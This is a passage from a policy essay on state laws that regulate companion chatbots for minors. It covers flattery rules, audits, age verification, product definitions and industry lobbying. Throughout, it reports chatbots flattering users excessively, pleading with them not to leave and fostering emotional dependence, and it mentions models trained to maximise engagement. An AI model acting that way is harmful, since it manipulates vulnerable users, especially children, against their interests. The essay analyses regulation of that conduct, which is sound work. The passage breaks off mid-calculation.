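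The episode counts against relying on purpose rules. OpenAI did not set out to flatter anyone, so a plaintiff would have struggled to show that the praise was "designed to" prolong use. An output rule would have applied regardless of intent. The episode is weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI reversed the change within days though no statute required it to. Companies have a reason to drop flattery that draws public ridicule, but a milder version that pleases users without attracting attention would be harder for any one company to give up.

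Users have also objected when companies made their chatbots less warm or intimate. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. Warmth was only part of the reason, since some users had other complaints about GPT-5. De Freitas and colleagues recall that users described something like grief after Replika's earlier removal of erotic role-play. Both changes affected one company's users while rival products stayed the same, a situation that a common rule is supposed to prevent.

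### Checking each type of rule

An outsider can check most settings with a phone. An auditor can open an account as a 14-year-old, without linking a parent, and keep chatting. The app should stop the session after 60 minutes and refuse further conversation once the day's total reaches 120 minutes. Any push notification in the following week suggests a violation. To test memory, the auditor can mention an invented dog's name on Monday and ask for it on Tuesday. If the chatbot answers correctly, memory was on. Failing to recall the name doesn't show that memory was off, because the app may still be using Monday's conversation in less obvious ways.

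The same test works for New York's twelve-hour limit if it uses a health problem instead of the dog. But Brinsa points out that the statute does not define a session, so an operator and an auditor could disagree about whether a conversation resumed after lunch is a new session.

Someone has to judge a chatbot's outputs, and judges disagree more as the categories become subtler. Two of the farewell study's researchers coded the replies separately, and their reliability scores for each app were between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they had worked out the categories together beforehand, and replies to a goodbye are easy to classify because the chatbot either accepts that the user is leaving or tries to keep her talking.

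Ordinary supportive conversation is harder to classify. Chu and colleagues sorted chatbot replies into seven categories, including emotional validation, caring, follow-up questions and agreement with a user's beliefs. They measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across user and chatbot messages together, the two human annotators reached 0.66. The language model that labelled the full set reached 0.70 with one of them and 0.59 with the other. A second language model agreed with the first on 75.6 per cent of the chatbot replies. A yes-or-no question would produce fewer disputes than seven categories. But the raters' disagreements were concentrated among validation, caring and questions, and a regulator has to draw lines among the same kinds of reply to separate warmth from manipulation.

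Published benchmarks are useful for comparing models but do not follow the statutes' wording. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues presented in 2025, sends a model 660 prompts and uses three other language models to label the replies for six manipulative patterns. It found at least one pattern in 48 per cent of the conversations, averaged across 14 models that are now old. One pattern, "user retention", includes fostering a sense of friendship. New York bans that for minors, but Oregon does not unless the chatbot simulates emotional dependence or romance. INTIMA, a benchmark from researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, uses 368 prompts to test whether a chatbot reinforces companionship or maintains boundaries. A poor score on either benchmark could help a prosecutor decide where to look, but it would not establish a violation.

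Sample size also limits comparisons between rivals. With 200 replies per app, the gap between PolyBuzz (59 per cent) and Chai (13.5 per cent) is far too large to be chance. But the gap between Replika (31 per cent) and Character.AI (26.5 per cent) could be, because its margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Two rivals that suspect each other of cheating on a goodbye rule would need a larger sample to tell whether a gap that small is real.

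This kind of test cannot establish purpose. Chu and colleagues used a statistical method to infer which replies a chatbot seems to favour from its behaviour, and they say that transcripts cannot reveal a platform's training objective. Evidence of purpose has to come from inside the company: the instructions given to the model, the rewards used in training, the results of comparison tests, and managers' messages about them. Companies occasionally publish some of this themselves. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, openly optimised it for engagement.

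None of these state laws combines purpose rules with independent audits. Adam's Law gives independent auditors access to the documents they reasonably need, but its list of banned outputs includes no purpose rules that auditors would need those documents to check. Washington and Oregon have purpose rules but no audits, so evidence of a developer's purpose would normally come out only in a lawsuit. Competitors can't see that evidence either. A developer can open a rival's app and watch it end a session at one hour, but can't tell whether the rival still rewards its model for keeping people talking.

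### One compliment under four laws

Suppose a 14-year-old shows a chatbot her first poem, which is pleasant but ordinary. The chatbot replies that it is one of the most honest poems it has ever read, that she has a rare gift, and that it would love to see what she writes tomorrow.

Washington's rule applies to praise that is both excessive and designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use. The chatbot's praise is probably excessive for an ordinary poem. Its invitation to come back tomorrow looks like an attempt to prolong use, but it could equally be what a writing teacher would say, and the transcript doesn't show which. The design would be clear if the operator's records showed that it had tested several compliments and kept the one that brought the most children back.

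Adam's Law does not address design. A reviewer compares the praise with the poem, and "a rare gift" is out of proportion to an unremarkable first attempt. That reply alone would not prove a violation, because the operator only has to take reasonable measures. An auditor would have to submit perhaps a hundred poems of varying quality and check whether the praise varied with quality. If the chatbot gave every poem the same praise, the operator would have trouble defending its measures.

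A single compliment from a chatbot would probably be lawful in Oregon, because the relevant rule covers a system of variable rewards or affirmations, not an isolated reply.

New York's law is the strictest. It bans flattery even when it isn't excessive, and it separately bans replies that are framed as the chatbot's personal opinions or that suggest it experiences human emotions. A chatbot that responds to a user's poem with "I would love to see what you write tomorrow" arguably breaks the ban on suggesting human emotions, even if the poem is excellent.

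The chatbot could instead tell her that the line about the empty bus stop works because it is specific, and that the second verse mostly repeats the first. She would still get encouragement, and she would learn something about poems. This reply should be allowed in Washington, Oregon and California. It also has a good chance of being allowed in New York, where the remaining doubt is whether literary criticism counts as a personal opinion.

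### Whether the rules suppress helpful warmth

A cautious company may make its chatbot cold to children, or keep them out, instead of drafting careful replies of this kind. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) argued that overbroad definitions in an earlier draft of New York's bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from them. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework help, and also raises free-speech concerns.

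These groups represent companies that would bear the costs, but their examples deserve serious consideration. Brinsa reports one from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child confides something painful and the chatbot answers, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." Many counsellors would approve of that answer, but in New York it could count as flattery, and it suggests a human emotion. In another example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. New York's memory limit might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. Adam's Law handles this case better because it exempts safety information.

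Supporters reply that children are less able than adults to discount what a chatbot tells them. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet in favour of the New York bill, argues that minors take a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, defended it as a way to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. The supporters' case is a reason for strict rules on secrecy, self-harm and emotional dependence, but a weaker reason to ban a kind word to a child who has just asked for help.

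The wellness app Flourish is evidence that a chatbot can be supportive without pressuring users to stay. It is designed to give emotional support, and none of its 200 replies to goodbyes was manipulative. This result covers only farewells, and a wellness app may make money differently from a romantic companion app. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the goodbye rules in Washington and Oregon would require chatbots to be less warm.

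The objection has more force against New York's broad bans on flattery and personal opinions. Their vague wording can also bring back the race that the law was meant to stop, even if every company believes it is complying. If one operator reads "flattery" strictly and removes all encouragement, while another reads it loosely and keeps most of it, teenagers will tend to prefer the second app. The cautious operator loses users by obeying the law, and will be tempted to read the word more loosely the next year.

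New York's attorney general could reduce the problem by issuing regulations, which the law authorises. The regulations would help most if they included example replies to a sad child, a proud child and a child saying goodbye, each marked as permitted or prohibited. Every operator could then test its chatbot against these examples before release.

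## Which users and products the laws cover

A rule on flattery, however clear, applies only to products that meet the statute's definition, and only when the operator has to treat the user as a minor. It sets a common minimum for competing developers only within those limits. If a companion app tones down its compliments to comply, a 15-year-old user may find the same compliments in a chatbot outside the definition, or in an app that has never asked for her age.

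### Three ways to define the product

California defines companion chatbots by what they can do. Both SB 243 and Adam's Law cover a conversational AI system that responds in a human-like way and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong conclude that a product can meet this definition without being built for companionship, so the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, names ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots. It adds that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. The analysis does not bind courts, but a judge could consult it as evidence of what legislators intended.

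Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds Washington's definition of a companion chatbot similar to California's. Washington's law has many exclusions, including some voice-activated speakers and teaching tools that stick to a curriculum and offer no open-ended companionship. Lawyers disagree about how broad the definition is. Mondaq's analysis takes these exclusions as evidence that legislators wanted a narrow definition, while a post on LexBlog warns that the wording could arguably cover common tools.

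According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Oregon's definition covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, whether platonic, intimate or romantic. A system can do this by, for example, personalising dialogue or remembering a user's preferences.

The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest coverage. According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), they cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut in the same group.

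The table applies the definitions to a companion app whose characters play devoted friends, a general assistant that remembers past chats, and a chatbot inside a search engine. The entries are interpretations of the laws' wording, since no court has ruled on these questions.

| Definition | Companion app | General assistant | Chatbot inside a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (California, Washington) | Yes | Probably | Only if it can sustain a relationship across interactions |
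| Relationship (Oregon) | Yes | Open to dispute | Probably not |
| Any conversational service (Colorado and others) | Yes | Yes | Possibly not, if the service mainly does something else |

An operator whose product barely meets a law's definition can change the product so that it no longer does. It could avoid California's definition by removing the chatbot's memory, because a chatbot that forgets everything after each session can hardly sustain a relationship. The law would still have done some good, since users would find the product somewhat easier to leave. Under Oregon's definition, an operator might call its companion an assistant, drop the word "friend" from its advertising and argue that it simulates no relationship, without changing the conversations much. In Colorado and similar states, a company could place the chatbot inside a larger service.

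Some companies already offer chat services that may fall outside these laws. *Google Search*, a risk assessment by the children's media group Common Sense Media, describes a chat box that Google added beneath its AI-generated search summaries in May 2026. The box opens a back-and-forth conversation and has no age gate specific to AI. A 13-year-old could use it to talk about her loneliness, but Google could argue that a search engine does not primarily simulate conversation.

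Exclusions for customer service raise a similar problem. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that many bills do not say whether an exclusion depends on a chatbot's primary purpose. A shop's chatbot that mostly tracks parcels but sometimes comforts lonely customers might count as a customer-service tool, a companion or both.

### Why it can pay not to ask

SB 243's rules for minors applied only when the operator knew the user was a minor, so a company could avoid the cost of following them by not asking users their age.

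In an illustrative example, an operator has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Applying the rules reduces its annual profit by $20 for each user they cover, and half of the minors tell the truth when asked their age.

| Legal test | Operator checks ages | Operator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $1 million | $0 |
| Determine age or protect everyone | $2 million, plus the cost of the checks | $20 million |

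Under the actual-knowledge test, asking users their ages costs the operator $1 million, because it then has duties to 50,000 children. A rival that does not ask pays nothing and can offer those children a more engaging product. A company that builds software to predict users' ages, as OpenAI has, would take on duties that a competitor without such software avoids.

The second row shows the approach in Adam's Law, which requires an operator to determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. With accurate age checks, the example operator loses $2 million on its 100,000 minors, compared with $20 million if it applies the protections to everyone. Checking therefore saves money if it costs less than $18 per user.

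The actual gap depends heavily on the product. According to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, an operator that protects everyone may not change the default settings until it actually knows that a user is not a child. Until then, adults would get at most an hour per session and two hours a day. The operator would also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in anyone. The maker of a homework assistant might accept these limits, but the maker of a romantic companion app would lose most of what it sells.

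Most of the twelve state laws fall between these two approaches. As Tobey and colleagues found, their rules for minors cover an operator that knows or has reason to know it is dealing with a minor. This test discourages wilful ignorance better than an actual-knowledge test does, especially for companion chatbots, whose users talk about their lives. If a girl complains about her ninth-grade maths teacher every evening, the operator has reason to know from its logs that she is a minor. But a company might still avoid analysing those logs, and its rivals could not easily tell. According to Mondaq's summary, the duties in Washington's law depend on whether an operator receives a user's age or offers a product that could reasonably be seen as directed toward minors. An operator whose app looks designed for adults therefore has some reason not to ask users their age at sign-up.

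Colorado and Georgia require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where estimation is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach features that can generate sexually explicit content. An operator whose chatbot flatters teenagers but refuses sexual requests may therefore have little duty to estimate ages in Georgia.

Age checks also burden users, who may have to provide a face scan or an identity document to use a chatbot. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, opposes requiring checks for all users and prefers a "child flag", a marker that identifies a user to services as a child. Adults could then skip the check, but services would mistake a teenager for an adult if the teenager's parents never set the flag.

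### The age signal and the web

California's Digital Age Assurance Act makes it harder for developers to remain unaware of a user's age. Operating system providers must ask for a user's age when an account is created and send apps a signal placing the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A developer must request the signal when a user downloads and launches its app. Eichen and Leong explain that the law treats a developer who receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range.

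Every app on a phone can receive the same age bracket, which helps coordinate competitors. If a 15-year-old's phone has her in the right bracket, she cannot avoid the rules by finding an app that lists her as 20. But one false birthday can give every app the wrong bracket. As passed in 2025, the act relies on the age the account holder enters and does not require proof.

The signal may also matter outside California. If Apple and Google send it from phones in other states, an operator in Washington could receive the age information that triggers its duties there. The companies might instead limit the signal to states that require it, partly for this reason.

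The signal may be unavailable when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. Adam's Law then relies on the standard in California's 2024 social media law, under which the operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general proposed detailed rules for that standard in May 2026 and is due to finish them by the end of the year. The draft permits facial age estimates, government ID checks, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. It does not accept a user's own statement of age or a line in the terms of service that bars minors.

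The web rule is therefore stricter than the app rule in one respect. A 15-year-old who entered a false age when setting up her phone may pass as an adult in an app, but she could not get access on the website just by typing the same age. An operator that wants fewer obstacles for new users has a reason to send them to its app.

Colorado's attorney general released draft rules on 11 August 2026. Eichen and Leong read them as accepting largely the same age-estimation techniques as California's draft. If the final versions keep that overlap, an operator could use one system in both states, and each company would have a better idea of what its competitors must do. Colorado's duty covers any publicly available conversational AI service, so the operator of a general assistant could not avoid it by arguing that the product is not a companion.

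### How often age estimates are wrong near 18

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published an evaluation of six algorithms that estimate age from face photographs. On a large set of visa photographs, the best algorithm was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best algorithm in 2014. Newer software is probably more accurate. The average covers adults of all ages, so it does not show how large the error is for 17-year-olds.

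If the age estimates form a bell curve centred on a person's true age, a mean absolute error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 × √(π/2), or about 3.9 years. A person aged 17½ is only 0.13 standard deviations below 18, so the software would estimate her age as 18 or over about 45 per cent of the time. The table compares this with software that has half the error, roughly 1.5 years, and with higher cut-offs for treating someone as an adult.

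| Cut-off age | 17½-year-olds who pass as adults, error 3.1 years | 22½-year-olds who fail, error 3.1 years | 17½-year-olds who pass as adults, error 1.5 years | 22½-year-olds who fail, error 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 45% | 12% | 40% | 1% |
| 21 | 18% | 35% | 3% | 21% |
| 25 | 3% | 74% | Under 0.1% | 91% |

Halving the software's error barely helps with 17½-year-olds when the cut-off is 18, because they are so close to it. Raising the cut-off helps much more, but then many young adults have to prove their age some other way. With the more accurate software and a cut-off of 25, nine in ten 22-year-olds would fail the check, because the software correctly estimates that they are under 25.

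Operators can compete on their choice of cut-off. An operator with a cut-off of 25 will annoy young adults, some of whom will try a rival with a cut-off of 18. The rival also keeps many 17-year-olds who pass as adults. A rule that operators must "reasonably" determine age does not specify a cut-off, so the final regulations would coordinate operators better if they set a maximum share of 17-year-olds who may pass as adults.

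OpenAI's system also predicts age from how an account behaves. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, says the company moves a user to its teenage version of ChatGPT if the system estimates that the user is under 18 or the user gives an age from 13 to 17. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, which would give them the adult product. The figure covers all minors, not just 17-year-olds, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

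An auditor would check a face-based system by recruiting volunteers with documented birth dates, mostly aged 16 to 20, and recording how many 17-year-olds pass and how many young adults fail. With 400 17-year-olds and a measured error rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The auditor should report results for women and men separately, since NIST found that error rates were almost always higher for female faces. Some volunteers should also try to cheat, for instance by holding up a photograph of an older sibling.

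The phone's age signal needs a different test. An auditor can set up a phone for a 15-year-old, install the app and check whether the children's defaults appear, then open the same chatbot in a browser and check again. This shows whether the operator uses the signal, but not how many children have phones set to the wrong age.

Age predictions based on behaviour are harder to check from outside, because a new test account has no history. Records of users who later proved their age would help, but they are a biased sample, because adults mistaken for teenagers have a strong reason to send in identification and teenagers mistaken for adults have a strong reason not to.

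### Google and the similar state bills

Developers have tried to influence which products the laws cover and when a user counts as a minor. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six were structured like Oregon's new law, but they limited lawsuits more tightly and carefully defined when the rules for minors applied. All except Georgia's also exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excused popular products from Google and Meta.

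Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in the drafting. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said lobbyists commonly supply the text of bills and use other groups to give the impression of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI as members, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google was consistent about what it wanted when it discussed individual provisions with legislators.

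The wording on age drew opposing objections. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's rules covered only minors with accounts. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition called such language a "technical loophole" because a company could know that a visitor was probably a child and still have no duty. Bagchi feared that Hawaii's wording would push companies to verify ages or collect too much information about users.

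All six states except Arizona now have companion-chatbot laws. In September McQue reported that some laws enacted in 2026 contained language that would exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. Hawaii's is the only law in Tobey and colleagues' comparison without exceptions for business tools or other narrow uses, so legislators there probably removed the exemption that Transformer had described.

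Similar wording does not by itself show that a company wrote a bill, because legislatures copy from each other and the industry's critics also circulate templates. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is model legislation from three advocacy groups that uses language from existing laws and bills where possible. The evidence of Google's influence is its lobbying and the exemptions it stood to gain from.

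Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for federal rules that would require chatbots to show persistent disclaimers, filter out romantic content, direct users at risk of self-harm to help and avoid promoting emotional dependency. It also calls for a ban on unpredictable rewards that encourage unhealthy use by children. Google argues that the government should regulate harmful outputs without creating new regimes that duplicate existing law. These proposals would suit a company that wants a common minimum standard, but Google would benefit more if that standard exempted chatbots inside search engines.

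### OpenAI's change of position

In August 2025, OpenAI urged California's Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had joined a comparable federal or European scheme (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter concerned the safety of the most advanced models, not companion chatbots, but its argument against inconsistent state requirements was general. OpenAI also asked the state to exempt small developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear.

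When California's legislature was considering two chatbot bills, technology groups preferred SB 243 to the stricter Assembly Bill 1064, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025). AB 1064 would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI then announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. In her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, accused the company of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety.

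By January 2026 OpenAI was working with Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064. The two organisations merged their competing ballot measures into one that would have required age assurance and banned simulated romance with children (Common Sense Media, 2026). A coalition of child-safety and technology-policy groups objected that such rules should go through the legislature, and OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign. The bill that became Adam's Law included parts of their framework.

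OpenAI helped negotiate that bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part and that the talks were sometimes heated. An OpenAI spokesperson described the other companies as "equally involved". Gizmodo, in *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, could not establish whether OpenAI's chief executive had influenced the text, and a person familiar with the matter denied that he and the governor had spoken directly that week.

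OpenAI explained its support for the bill in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter to Newsom dated 28 August. It argued that AI is not social media, that teenagers use ChatGPT mostly to learn and create, and that the bill preserved responsible uses of memory. It wrote that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That figure does not show how many also use it for companionship, because a teenager can use it for both.

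The bill's June text, as described by the Assembly committee, would have required chatbots to forget children's conversations by default and delete the records within 48 hours, unless a parent agreed to persistent memory. The final law drops the 48-hour deletion rule and applies the looser memory rule to 16- and 17-year-olds. This matches what OpenAI wanted, but does not prove that OpenAI caused the change.

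The final text reflects other companies' requests more clearly. In April, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless amended and asked legislators to define privacy and discrimination harms by reference to existing state and federal law. The final text does so almost word for word. Legislators also limited the data restrictions to information gathered through the chatbot and removed the mention of punitive damages, two other points the coalition had raised. But they kept "severe and reasonably foreseeable" emotional harm to a reasonable child, which the coalition had called incredibly difficult to interpret, and left "periodically" undefined. The coalition welcomed the use of the existing age signal because companies would not have to build a second system.

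### Services that exclude minors

Adam's Law places much lighter duties on operators that do not admit children. These operators must still determine users' ages and publish how they do it, but they are exempt from design duties such as session limits and risk assessments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, must still comply with the age-assurance rules, and public prosecutors can sue if it does not. Forlini therefore overstates the exemption in reporting that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18.

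This exemption makes sense if the age checks work. A service with no teenage users does not compete for teenagers, so it gains nothing from other companies' restraint, and exempting it does not harm them. But if the checks fail, the exemption rewards a company that does have teenage users. In the model above, a face scan with a cut-off of 18 let through at least 40 per cent of 17½-year-olds, who would then use a product built for adults without the protections for children.

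The exemption could cover Character.AI as well as Anthropic. The Assembly committee noted that Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after the lawsuits over its product. If it keeps that ban, the company most closely associated with the deaths that led to these laws will be exempt from almost all the design duties in Adam's Law, and children's safety on its app will depend mainly on how well it keeps them out.

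### Equal rules or an advantage

The exemption for chatbots inside other services helps companies that already have a search engine or social network, and leaves stand-alone rivals such as ChatGPT and Character.AI under the full rules. A company that wanted only equal rules would have no reason to seek it, so it is the clearest sign in these bills that companies sought an advantage. Legislators might also have wanted to exempt products such as a travel site's booking assistant.

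The actual-knowledge tests and limits on lawsuits apply to large and small operators alike, so they weaken the minimum requirements for everyone. Companies may have sought them simply because they wanted less regulation, rather than to coordinate with competitors or harm them.

OpenAI's support for Adam's Law has more than one possible explanation. The law binds OpenAI as well as its rivals, and a developer might reasonably want a common rule for the conduct it covers. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days before its letter to Newsom, and its own rules already prohibited romantic engagement with minors, claims to be human and encouragement of emotional dependence. The law would therefore require less change from OpenAI than from a companion app without such rules, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. The American Innovators Network told the Assembly committee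 that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. OpenAI also faced lawsuits, a recent fight over AB 1064 and the prospect of more state bills, so it may have backed the law partly to avoid a worse one.

The record suggests that companies want both equal rules and a competitive advantage, with the motive varying by provision and probably by company. Google and OpenAI both publicly endorse the shared bans on romance and emotional dependence, and both would have to obey them, so those provisions seem meant to set equal rules. The product exemptions look more like attempts to gain an advantage. A company could show that it sincerely wants a common minimum by supporting a bill that covers its own chatbot in every product where it appears.

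## What auditors can verify

A common minimum standard reassures a developer only if someone can tell when its rivals fall short. Adam's Law assigns part of this job to independent auditors, whom large operators must hire and pay. These audits should show whether an operator has safety procedures and follows them, but they may show much less about how often its chatbot breaks the rules.

### Who needs an audit

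An operator already in the market must complete its first child safety audit by 1 January 2029, 18 months after the law's main duties begin. A company that launches its first companion chatbot after that date needs an audit before the launch. Operators must then repeat the audit every two years, and one audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification, but only if its own risk assessment shows the change increases the risk to children.

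Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt. Operators that exclude children are also exempt, so no auditor has to examine whether their age checks keep children out.

The threshold is based on a company's total revenue. A search company with a little-used companion chatbot therefore needs an audit if it admits children, while a companion app with $400 million in revenue and millions of teenage users does not. Specialist companion apps did far worse than most general assistants in Liao's suicide-risk tests, and their operators are probably the most likely to fall below the threshold. The exemption spares small companies a heavy fixed cost, but it also leaves large developers without audited evidence about the small rivals their users might move to.

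### Which version of the audit rules applies

Adam's Law has two versions of its audit section, and a separate bill on AI auditors, Assembly Bill 1405, determines which one applies. The longer version, which has its own rules on independence, applies only if AB 1405 did not become law and take effect by 1 January 2027.

AB 1405 became law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes, dated 9 September, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law. Under California's ordinary rule, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which just meets the deadline for the shorter version to apply. That version does not require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the official digest at the top of the act, reproduced by GovBuddy, still mentions the requirement.

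The shorter version leaves the rules on auditor independence to AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or have an interest in the operator that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the operator in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the operator during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final text lets them accept one as soon as the audit ends.

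These rules bind registered auditors, but unregistered auditors can do this work until AB 1405 prohibits it on 1 January 2029. The first audits are due by that day, so auditors will probably carry out most of them in 2028, when the registry may not yet exist. Adam's Law defines the audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor", but in 2028 there may be no detailed rules on what independence means. The state could narrow this gap by opening the registry early, though registration would remain voluntary until 2029.

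In California, the operator chooses and pays its auditor, so even a registered auditor depends on the operator for its fee and perhaps for its next contract. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative for pollution audits in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For others, a central scheme assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee and re-checked some of their readings. Auditors in the central scheme were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

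### What the audit measures

The auditor must report whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" for complying with the law, which is different from measuring how often the chatbot fails. Suppose an operator's policy is to test for excessive flattery with 50 prompts before each release. If the chatbot flattered children excessively in 1 per cent of conversations, the test would still find nothing 61 per cent of the time. The auditor could then truthfully report that the operator had a policy and followed it.

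The report must also document the tests of the operator's safeguards and describe any material deviations from the law. A good auditor could use these requirements to criticise a 50-prompt test. But the law does not expressly require the auditor to run new tests, and it sets no acceptable failure rate. Knox and colleagues found SB 243 similarly unclear about how effective an operator's safeguards had to be.

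The trade group TechNet opposed mandatory audits, arguing in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that they are costly and do not necessarily produce better safety outcomes than robust internal evaluation. This argument has some force against an audit that mainly reviews the company's internal evaluation. But such an audit could still expose an operator that had no policy, skipped its own tests or ignored a bad result. Operators must also keep the documentation and the unredacted report, which can serve as evidence, for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. If those documents show that managers saw a failure and released the product anyway, a prosecutor is much closer to proving an intentional violation, which carries a higher penalty.

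### Who sees the results

The auditor gives the full report to the operator. Within 30 business days, the operator must send the attorney general a summary, and one of its officers must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the operator must post a high-level summary on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy. The report stays confidential, but the attorney general may use it in enforcement.

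AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available to them. These disclosures may never leave the operator, because the summary sent to the attorney general doesn't have to cover them. An operator that showed its auditor very little could omit that fact from the summary, and the attorney general would have less reason to suspect a problem and ask for the full report.

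Rivals see only the public summary. Under earlier versions of the bill, they would also have seen an annual report from the attorney general on industry-wide compliance rates and common deficiencies. In its analysis, the Senate Appropriations Committee expected major annual costs from that report. Legislators dropped the report, along with researchers' access to audit data and the attorney general's power to write the audit rules. Later amendments also removed a requirement that auditors send their reports directly to the attorney general (CalMatters, 2026).

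Industry groups had objected to much of this, but not every change that weakened the bill came from them. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that wanted the bill to protect users of all ages, had asked for audits every two years instead of every year.

Losing the industry-wide figures makes coordination harder, because a developer in the stag hunt holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Published compliance rates would have given it some basis for that confidence.

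### Three levels of access

If an auditor suspects that an app makes children feel guilty about logging off, what they can prove depends on the kind of access the operator allows.

With **black-box access**, the auditor opens test accounts, says goodbye many times and records the replies. One recording is enough to prove that the chatbot can plead with a child, and many recordings give a failure rate under the test conditions. The recordings do not show how often real children get such replies or why the chatbot produces them.

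With access to **logs and settings**, an auditor can sample real conversations in which users say goodbye, compare age groups, and see whether the chatbot pleaded with users to stay more after an update. The auditor can also check which default settings applied to which accounts. These records are the best evidence of what happened to users, but reviewing them exposes children's private conversations to another reader. Rare failures, such as a detector missing a suicidal user, are also hard to find.

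**Internal documents and training records**, such as training rewards and managers' messages, can prove a developer's purpose and knowledge. Auditors still need to test the chatbot, because these records cannot establish how it behaves.

Adam's Law entitles auditors to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for their work. That plainly includes policies and test results. Whether it includes chat logs, or a version of the chatbot that auditors can run thousands of tests on, is less clear. Operators may require auditors to read material on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions protect trade secrets and children's privacy, but they would make it hard to analyse a large sample of logs.

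### How many clean conversations are enough

No state has set a maximum failure rate for these duties. Suppose a regulator chose 0.1 per cent, or one failure per 1,000 conversations. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* in each independent conversation, the chance that it gets through *n* conversations without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor finds the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

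**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n***

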